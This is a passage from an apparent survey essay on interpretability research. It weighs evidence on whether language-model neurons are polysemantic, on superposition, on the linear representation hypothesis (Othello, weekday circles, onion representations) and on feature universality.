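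The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron looks more specific if those weak responses are ignored. He calls the figure a rough pointer from preliminary audits. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small.

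Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. Even if the estimate is right, nobody yet understands 2–4% of those poles, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They list three findings that would have shown neurons to be the wrong unit of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, so that only clusters or directions made sense. Each neuron might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron fires.

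The experimenters studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the experimenters set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

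The rise in loss is small, but Bushnaq's warning applies here too. Suppose the loss is 2.0, that better training could remove at most 0.3 of it, and that this removable part is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the loss and takes the removable part from 0.3 to 0.358. On these assumptions, the altered model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute. So the weak activations each carry little information but perhaps a useful amount together. Similarly, in 2022 Anthropic researchers tried an activation function meant to discourage superposition and came to suspect that superposition persisted in the smaller activations.

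Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove each strong activation and which later ones used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, responded mainly to Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues do not deny that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

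AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire somewhere in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because a neuron for Colorado, for example, rarely fires on random text, so a vague description such as "American places" might do almost as well. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be harder.

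In a harder test, the experimenters switched a neuron off, which raised the loss, and then put in simulated activations that a model had predicted token by token from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult if the descriptions fitted only by accident.

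### Circuits of neurons and what neurons write

Research outside Goodfire suggests something similar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many components are needed to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. If neurons mixed features arbitrarily, each feature would involve many neurons, so a circuit of neurons should be larger than a circuit of autoencoder directions. Arora and colleagues found that the neuron circuits were as small as the autoencoder circuits and reproduced the behaviour as faithfully. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject.

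This removes a practical reason for preferring autoencoders but does not fully settle whether neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron can take part in both a small circuit for verb agreement and an unrelated circuit for chemistry, and studying one task at a time would not reveal the overlap.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons through their outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so they asked what that direction means for the rest of the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which another Anthropic team had described in the Transformer Circuits Thread as a way to find concepts that a model can put into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

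One of their examples, a neuron in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows why it matters whether a neuron is judged by its inputs or its output. The neuron fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks badly polysemantic if judged by its inputs. But its only effect on the output is to make "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

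Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This differs from the original picture of superposition, in which the neurons that store the concept of a car could just as well be dog detectors.

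Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. A direction that was an arbitrary mixture of concepts would steer models poorly, because strengthening one concept would also strengthen the others.

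The output test measures what a neuron contributes, but it is less informative about whether the neuron fires only on relevant inputs. If a neuron that writes "John" also fires on inputs unrelated to anyone called John, and later layers cancel the effect, the output shows no sign of the unrelated firing.

### Replies to the neuron studies

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed reply so far, covering 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The experimenters allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss for each model and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token.

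The share of neurons needed per token fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models that aren't mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

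This study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. Once inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. When the experimenters sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

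The rising number of neurons used per token is a problem for understanding a large model by reading its neurons, since nobody can follow 286,000 of them at every token. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a model whose neurons each represented exactly one concept would also use more of them per token as it grew, if it detected more features of the text. The same group has announced a labelling study that would test the 90% estimate directly.

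A deeper problem is that it's unclear what counts as one job. With enough ingenuity, a person or a language model can find a common theme in almost any collection of texts. For example, "places and disasters in the American West" could be one concept or two. Tigges and colleagues reply that a neuron's connections matter more than whether its texts look alike. This is reasonable, but researchers must then decide how similar two sets of connections have to be to count as one mode. The most informative comparison is with random directions. If raters found one main job for 70% of random directions, a score of 90% for neurons would mean much less than if they found one for only 10%.

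The choice of texts matters too. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) finds the Goodfire work interesting and well thought through, but recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

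Other critics think that the claim, even if true, changes little. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's account, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

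Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right. Knowing that a neuron detects Colorado doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce a legal argument, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Tigges, Shone and their colleagues weakened Potts's objection in November by adding measurements to what had been an informal essay.

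### Overlap in the residual stream without overlap in the neurons

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who has worked on the mathematics of computing with overlapping features, offers a way to keep part of the theory. She expects a well-trained transformer near full capacity to use something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, and she gives four reasons.

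The first problem is noise. Suppose an MLP runs many small circuits on shared neurons, and the current token needs only a few of them. Signals from the active circuits leak into the inactive ones, which then produce output when they should produce none. The next layer processes that output as if it were information. The largest errors therefore appear in the second layer, so a toy model with one layer of computation can seem to work well without the problem ever arising.

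Her second reason is that the residual stream needs compression far more. Qwen3-32B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and all 1.6 million of the model's neurons read from it and write to it. With 320 neurons for each dimension, their output directions cannot all be perpendicular. If a substantial share of the neurons contribute different concepts, the stream must carry more features than it has dimensions. Clean neurons therefore make superposition in the residual stream more likely, unless most neurons repeat one another's outputs.

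Third, a network could in principle correct the errors caused by sharing neurons, but the correction would also take neurons, and Linsefors thinks the saving would probably not be worth it. Her last reason is an empirical result from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into separately acting components. The MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons, whereas computation in superposition should give more.

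The obvious objection is that models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a fact does not need its own neuron, because a model can recall it by adding up contributions from several neurons with related meanings, each of which also helps with other facts. A few hundred thousand reusable concepts can combine in far more than a few hundred thousand ways.

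Direct evidence about the residual stream is still limited. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study virtual weights, the effects that one feature would have on another through the residual stream. They calculate each weight from the direction in which the first feature writes and the direction from which the second reads. If the stream were wide enough, the virtual weights between unrelated features would be zero. In a narrow stream, many pairs have a non-zero weight because their directions overlap. Turner and colleagues call such a weight interference if it is useless or harmful to the model.

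They had earlier seen a possible sign of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, where many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the two features each one connects were never active together. But those features came from a learned dictionary, so the observation is not independent confirmation. The paper, published in August 2026, also assumes that neurons are polysemantic. Three months later Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, disputed that assumption.

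### Refinement or retreat?

Linsefors's position is partly a refinement that follows from the theory's existing claims, and partly a retreat that drops a failed prediction but keeps the theory's name.

The case for refining the theory is that it only ever predicted overlap where dimensions are scarce. All layers share the residual stream as a bottleneck, but each has its own neurons, so compression should matter most in the stream. Her argument about noise comes from toy models, not the new data. The original definition of a feature, as something that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron, also allows for neurons to mix fewer concepts as models grow.

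The history looks more like a retreat. Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as an explanation for the scarcity of neurons that each respond to a single concept, and most of that scarcity may not have been real. Their toy models did make single neurons serve many features when the features were sparse enough. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) went further with an MLP layer that detects pairs of features and needs only about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, ignoring slower-growing factors. For 1,000 features, that means on the order of 100 neurons for nearly half a million pairs. Nobody presented this as something real transformers would avoid. Linsefors published her view in late November 2026, after the neuron studies had appeared.

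The neurons in Cammarata's small image classifiers did not mix unrelated concepts either, so the original claim cannot be defended by arguing that neurons keep concepts separate only in large models.

Defenders of superposition can also loosen the theory by dropping the idea that the packing is arbitrary. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that polysemantic structure in language models is not random and that it transfers between models with different architectures and training. They trace it to stable associations of meaning that people do not fully understand. Related work with artificial representations of internet text shows that when features tend to occur together, overlap between them can help the network read them instead of just adding noise. A network would then have a reason to put related features in similar directions. This version of superposition predicts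 neurons that combine related things, as does Cammarata's recursive generalization, so finding such neurons no longer favors either account.

Researchers could test the recovery step by choosing several thousand neurons at random in the later layers of a language model and tracing, from the weights, which earlier neurons supply the feature each one detects. Superposition in the MLPs predicts that many features arrive as combinations of neurons that mainly detect unrelated things. Copying the activations of such a combination into the model's run on a different text should then switch the later neuron on, while copying the activation of any one earlier neuron should not. If a search this large finds almost no such combinations, the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts is wrong; if it finds thousands, Cammarata's view that the car circuit is a fluke of interpretation is wrong.

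A second experiment could test Linsefors's version on results nobody has seen yet. Researchers would train language models on the same text and vary the number of neurons and the width of the residual stream separately. Her account implies that removing neurons should leave each remaining neuron with a single function, perhaps a broader one, while narrowing the stream should increase interference between unrelated features. Halving the width should raise a typical overlap by about 40%. If removing neurons instead made each remaining one take on unrelated functions, that would restore some of the support the original theory has lost.

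For now, superposition partly meets the requirement that its mechanism be confirmed. Independent methods have found it in small systems, and the token directions in the final matrix of language models overlap. But the mixing of unrelated features that superposition was meant to explain seems to be uncommon in MLP neurons, where researchers have looked hardest. Superposition would fail the requirement if the residual stream also turned out to carry no more features than it has dimensions.

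## The linear representation hypothesis

Superposition can occur only among features that have directions, so any doubt about the linear representation hypothesis also applies to superposition. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a method such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.

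### The weak and strong forms

Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase without saying whether it covered all the features a network uses or only some. Lewis Smith separated the strong form (all features) from the weak form (some features) in 2024.

One genuine counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features have directions, and finding a feature without one doesn't contradict that. Read literally, the weak form is also true. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books and political leaning. But the weak form doesn't predict which other features will have directions.

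Good examples have misled researchers before. In early word-vector models, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, completed 75% of analogies like this in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

### Directions that group words, measure concepts and steer outputs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that researchers had been making under one name:

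- **Subspace:** the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", and to every other pair that differs only in gender.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the probability that the next word will be female.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the activation makes a female word more likely and leaves other concepts, such as the language of the text, unchanged.

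The first claim implies a version of the second. If λ is the final activation vector and γ is a word's vector (its row in the language-model head), the word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ). The constant of proportionality cancels when we compare two words:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all the gender differences point the same way, a single direction measures gender for every pair of words. An ordinary probe might also learn that French texts in its training set are mostly about men, but the gender direction would not reflect that correlation.

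Steering a concept usually takes a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose the model reads gender as the activation's dot product with (1, 0) and language as its dot product with (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both readings by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and the language reading by 1 − 1 = 0, so it changes gender alone.

The angle between the two reading directions is 45 degrees, but the model's predictions do not determine this angle. With an activation of (2, 1), the readings are 2 for gender and 3 for language. Another model with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would get the same readings from an activation of (2, 3). In general, multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and all the activations by the transpose of A's inverse leaves every probability the same. Training rewards only the probabilities, so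 there is no obvious reason why ordinary angles should mean anything.

Park and colleagues therefore chose a different way to measure angles, the causal inner product. It makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently of each other, as gender and language can. Their formula is

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. They proved that an inner product of this kind converts the direction that measures a concept into the vector that steers it. In the example, it would convert (1, 0) into (1, −1). The formula rests on the assumption that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen word says little about an independent concept. Even then, the assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 without a principle that favoured this choice.

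In LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta, they found directions for gender, translation, plurals, and countries and their capitals, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. Directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. However, Lee and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also challenges the original interpretation of these angles.

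The pairs also limit which concepts the definitions cover, since the Golden Gate Bridge has no counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues later extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tested it on more than 900 related concepts in two families of models.

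### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that anyone making one of them has to state which changes of coordinates leave a representation "the same". Some changes preserve lengths and angles, and others preserve only whether points lie on a common line or plane. A claim about the angle between two features makes sense only if all the allowed changes preserve angles.

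When the matrix A above changes the coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them directly, but the result depends on the coordinates. In one well-known study, researchers took a single vector for a model's tendency to refuse requests and added it to activations, where its length matters, and also removed its direction from activations, where its length does not. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but point out that they test different claims.

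Attention layers are a stricter case. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors, and in the basic design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose does not change what the model computes. The angle between two query vectors therefore depends on how the weights are written rather than on the function they compute.

Some linear properties do survive such changes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes an "all-or-none" theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, either all models that give the same output probabilities have a given linear property, or none do. This applies to two descriptions of one model, but not to separately trained models, because their probabilities never match exactly.

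### What a testable claim looks like

Lee and colleagues turn their requirements for a testable claim into a formula. Once researchers have fixed the model, the layer, the feature f and the set of inputs, f counts as linear at that layer if some weights W and b satisfy

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, ℓ measures the probe's error, E averages the error over the inputs, and ε is the largest average error allowed. An example would be the claim that a linear probe at layer 12 of a certain model identifies French web pages with at most 2% error. This could turn out to be false.

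The formula describes only how a representation forms. Saying that the model uses the representation requires a separate claim about the effect of an intervention. Even a claim about formation has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit the probe, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can fit any labels for up to 4,097 texts, unless the texts' vectors are affinely dependent.

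This proposal makes the hypothesis scientific, but it limits each claim to one feature in one place in one model. Researchers who establish that a model represents French linearly still have to test sarcasm separately, and test both again in the next model.

### Why training might produce directions

A good theory of why features become directions could replace this long list of separate claims. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) builds one from how language models learn to predict words. In the paper's simplified language, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

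Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open, and assumes that the odds of male against female are the same in all of them and for every pair of words. By the formula for the odds, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) then have the same product with the activation vector of every such context. The two differences are therefore identical, and so parallel, within the space that those activation vectors span. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that equal odds are a strong assumption for real language.

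The second argument drops this condition and considers contexts that determine whether the next word is male or female. After such a context, the model should give the word of the wrong gender a probability of zero, which would require the product of the activation with the gender difference to grow without limit. Many directions of the gender difference would achieve this, but gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually turns it towards one that depends on the contexts and not on the pair of words. In the limit of endless training, the gender differences of all the pairs therefore point in the same direction. The theorem covers a simplified part of the training problem, with fixed context vectors and only one concept.

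In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions obtained from different pairs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues derived a French–Spanish direction from translated sentences and compared it with directions derived from 27 sets of word pairs. It was most similar to the directions for related languages, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

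*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) starts from identifiability theory, the study of how far a network's training determines what it represents. Suppose hidden facts z about a scene, such as whether it contains an elephant, produce a picture x = g(z), and a network turns the picture into an activation vector y = f(x). Both steps can be highly nonlinear. The paper relies on a theorem that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss, the two steps combined, f(g(z)), are linear. The network then undoes the nonlinearity of g and recovers the facts, up to a linear mixture.

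To illustrate this in an earlier version of the paper, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball, and the sum was close to its vector for a picture of both. Adding the pixels of the two pictures did not work the same way. But the theorem assumes that the hidden facts lie on a sphere and that the network has exactly as many dimensions as there are facts. The second assumption rules out superposition, which Klindt and colleagues were trying to explain. They also warn that some facts, such as the direction an object faces, may fit a curved space better than a straight line.

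A more serious problem with the language-model theorems is that Park's and Jiang's groups both analyse the product λ·γ, which occurs only at the last layer, whereas the evidence for directions is usually strongest in the middle layers. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, probes and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Lee and colleagues also found that reported nonlinear representations came most often from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

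A simpler argument does apply to every layer. A neuron can extract a feature with a single weighted sum if the feature lies along a direction, so a network should tend to store information in this form if later neurons use it. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict which features will be linear or how close to linear they will be.

### The Othello board

The most famous test of the hypothesis used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of legal moves, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes succeeded but linear ones did poorly, which looked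 like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe's task to classifying each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Method | Accuracy at the earliest point | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each square's most common state at that move | 61.8% | 61.8% |
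| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. This is an "exclusive or", which no linear classifier can compute from its two inputs. Over a full game, slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would score about 73%. The linear colour probe did hardly any better.

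The network also uses the directions. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations from "yours" towards "mine" for one square, then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors with the push and 2.72 without it. The more complicated editing method, based on nonlinear probes, averaged 0.12 errors.

The network's weights gave separate evidence for the "empty" direction. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first attention layer writes when a player fills a square, and found that it pointed almost opposite to "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. But the board representation does not fully explain how the network finds legal moves, because late in the game the network often computed them at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board.

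Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, called the discovery evidence of the hypothesis's "real predictive power". A sceptic could reply that it only rescued the hypothesis after a failed test. The hypothesis didn't imply that the relevant feature was "mine" rather than "black", and if the new probe had failed too, researchers could have kept looking for another feature. Nanda and colleagues raise a related problem themselves. If a neuron's output were the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

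The result is still more than a redefinition. Nanda's group changed the labels by a single rule, the same for all 64 squares, and the accuracy of the linear probes rose sharply at every layer. The new feature also makes sense independently of the probe, because the rules for a legal move depend on which discs are one's own. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives this reason and reports nearly the same accuracies as Nanda's group, from 90.8% to 99.5%. The interventions also worked, though they could have failed. I would count Othello as a partly successful prediction, because the hypothesis led researchers to expect some linear description but not this particular one.

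### Circles, helices and onions

Days of the week are awkward for a single direction. If Monday to Sunday lay in order along a line, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, although it comes right before it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that models arrange the days in a circle instead, as they describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Day k sits near the point

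(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in a plane, and moving forward two days means turning by about 103 degrees. They found similar circles for the months. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to calculate with days and months.

Other researchers studied three models as they added two-digit numbers and found the numbers arranged in a helix, which combines a circle with a line. Lee and colleagues list both the circle and the helix as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis.

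In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two weekdays have any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B, and their results complicate the weekday example. They fitted a closed curve through the seven days and moved the activation around it in equal steps. If the curve were a continuous scale, the output should have changed steadily. When they moved the activation at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day, then shifted rapidly on the way to the next. The effect was smoother when they moved it at layers near the output.

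Engels and colleagues reported that the time of day moves a day's representation towards that of the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found this too, but clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the representation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour it predicted. Moving the representation along a separate direction, from early to late, changed the prediction by one or two hours.

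Time of day therefore looks like an ordinary linear feature, and the weekdays look more like seven separate states than one continuous circular feature. The weekdays then fit the original hypothesis better, since each day could have its own direction. But the directions for neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart and overlap by 0.62, so reading one day also picks up much of the next. It is also less clear whether the model uses the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 studies showing that patterns in the training text can produce such shapes, and that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculation.

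The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps all its information about the sequence in a single activation vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences. A network with 1,024 units gave each position in the sequence its own subspace, but one with 64 units used the same direction for an item wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of the vector. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network reads the item with the largest vector first, then peels it away to reach the next.

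Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 3.52 stores three digits at different scales, and multiplying by one constant and adding another will not, in general, recover the middle digit. One has to find the 3 and subtract it first.

### Can a feature have several dimensions?

Engels and colleagues responded to their discovery by widening the definition of a feature, so that a feature can occupy several dimensions provided it doesn't break down into simpler ones. Yao and colleagues agree that circles are compatible with linearity, because an invertible change of coordinates turns a plane into a plane, just as it turns a line into a line.

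This reply is reasonable, but it can make the hypothesis untestable. Any seven points lie in some flat space of at most six dimensions, so the average vectors for the seven days of the week had to lie in a linear subspace, though they didn't have to fit in two dimensions. A multidimensional version is testable only if it states the number of dimensions beforehand. Even then, it doesn't predict how the points are arranged within those dimensions, so the circle is an additional finding that the wider definition allows.

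Onion representations remain a counterexample even under the wider definition. A subspace that contains a vector also contains every longer and shorter copy of it, so no subspace can separate positions that differ only in scale. Defenders of the strong form could limit it to transformers, since the counterexample comes from a recurrent network. But the claim would no longer cover neural networks in general, and the theoretical arguments for linearity don't clearly justify the restriction. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, argue that linearity comes from the way models learn probabilities, not from their architecture.

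### How often a fact has to appear in training

The weak form would be much more useful with a rule for which features become linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, came closest to finding one. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map

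o ≈ Ws + b

from the model's activation s for the subject ("France") to its final activation o, from which it predicts the object ("Paris"). To test the map, they used it to calculate an edit that should make the model give another subject's answer, and recorded how often the edit worked.

This success rate rose with the number of times that subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone. The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average count passed about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when during training the model reached the count, so very common relations were already linear early in training.

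Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, far below the threshold. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently stored many of these facts in a form that one linear map could not capture.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether linearity could predict frequency. They trained a statistical model on OLMo to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training data from how linear its relations were, then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on different text. The estimate was within a factor of ten for 65% of the terms, compared with 42% when they used only the language model's accuracy and confidence, and 31% when they always guessed the average. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

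Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. In one of the two transfers, estimates of how often two terms appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

The thresholds were measured in only three models rather than derived from a theory, so they don't determine the threshold for a fourth. Models are also most accurate on common facts, so frequency may not be what makes a relation linear. In 2026 Lee and colleagues still listed as open questions whether frequency causes linearity and whether it is the only factor. The 2026 studies that Gupta and colleagues cite connect text statistics to the shapes of representations, but they don't test the thresholds.

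An experiment could settle whether frequency in the training text causes relations to become linear. Researchers could invent sets of country-currency pairs, insert each set into the training text 250, 1,000 or 4,000 times, and check which relations become linear. If the relations in the sets inserted 4,000 times did not become linear, frequency alone would not be enough.

### Scores for the two forms

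| Mark | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Failed | Passed |
| Quantitative predictions | Partly passed, barely | Untested |
| Risky tests passed | Partly passed | Failed |
| Confirmation of the mechanism | Partly passed | Failed |

The strong form is compact because it makes one claim about every feature, but the onion representations show that it is false. Nobody has tested it quantitatively, because nobody has derived a number from it that applies to all features. A narrower version, limited to transformers and to subspaces of a stated size, might do better, but researchers would have to define its terms before testing it.

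The weak form fails on compactness because researchers have to add a separate claim for almost every feature they study. It scores partially on quantitative predictions because the alignment predicted by Jiang's theory appears almost exactly in simulations but only loosely in LLaMA-2. Merullo's thresholds would raise that score if someone could calculate them in advance for a new model. The weak form gets credit for a risky test in Othello, although no result there could have refuted the bare claim that some features are linear. The mechanism score also rests mainly on Othello, where the interventions and the weights both supported directions that probes had found. Steering experiments show that directions affect the output of large language models too, but researchers have rarely traced from the weights how such a model writes a direction and reads it back.

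## Universality of features and circuits

Researchers who find a direction for French in one model have to look for it again in the next, unless different networks learn the same things. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers of different designs, and in some networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

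They also explained why finding correlated neurons in different networks would not establish universality. A neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures, but they represent different features. Good evidence would require several well-understood features that appear in many networks, connected by the same pattern of weights.

### What the strong and weak forms forbid

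In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the strong form of the universality claim, that models learn the same features and circuits every time, separately from the weak form, that they share only common principles. Barez and colleagues describe the weak form as models using the same algorithm, even where their internal representations differ.

The strong form predicts that two networks with the same design, data and training procedure will learn the same features even if they start from different random weights. One pair that learned different features would refute it. The weak form rules out only a network that solves the task by a method outside the shared family. It can be tested only if researchers describe the family before they examine the next network. Otherwise they can widen the family to include whatever they find.

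Olah and colleagues suggested that if the strong form of universality were true, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and use it for every model. Researchers would have to study a few important models, and hope that these stopped changing every year, if universality were mostly false.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Small networks can learn it, and researchers can work out almost completely how they do it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where 113 wraps around to 0, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs, and learned to add the rest only after about 10,000 passes through them.

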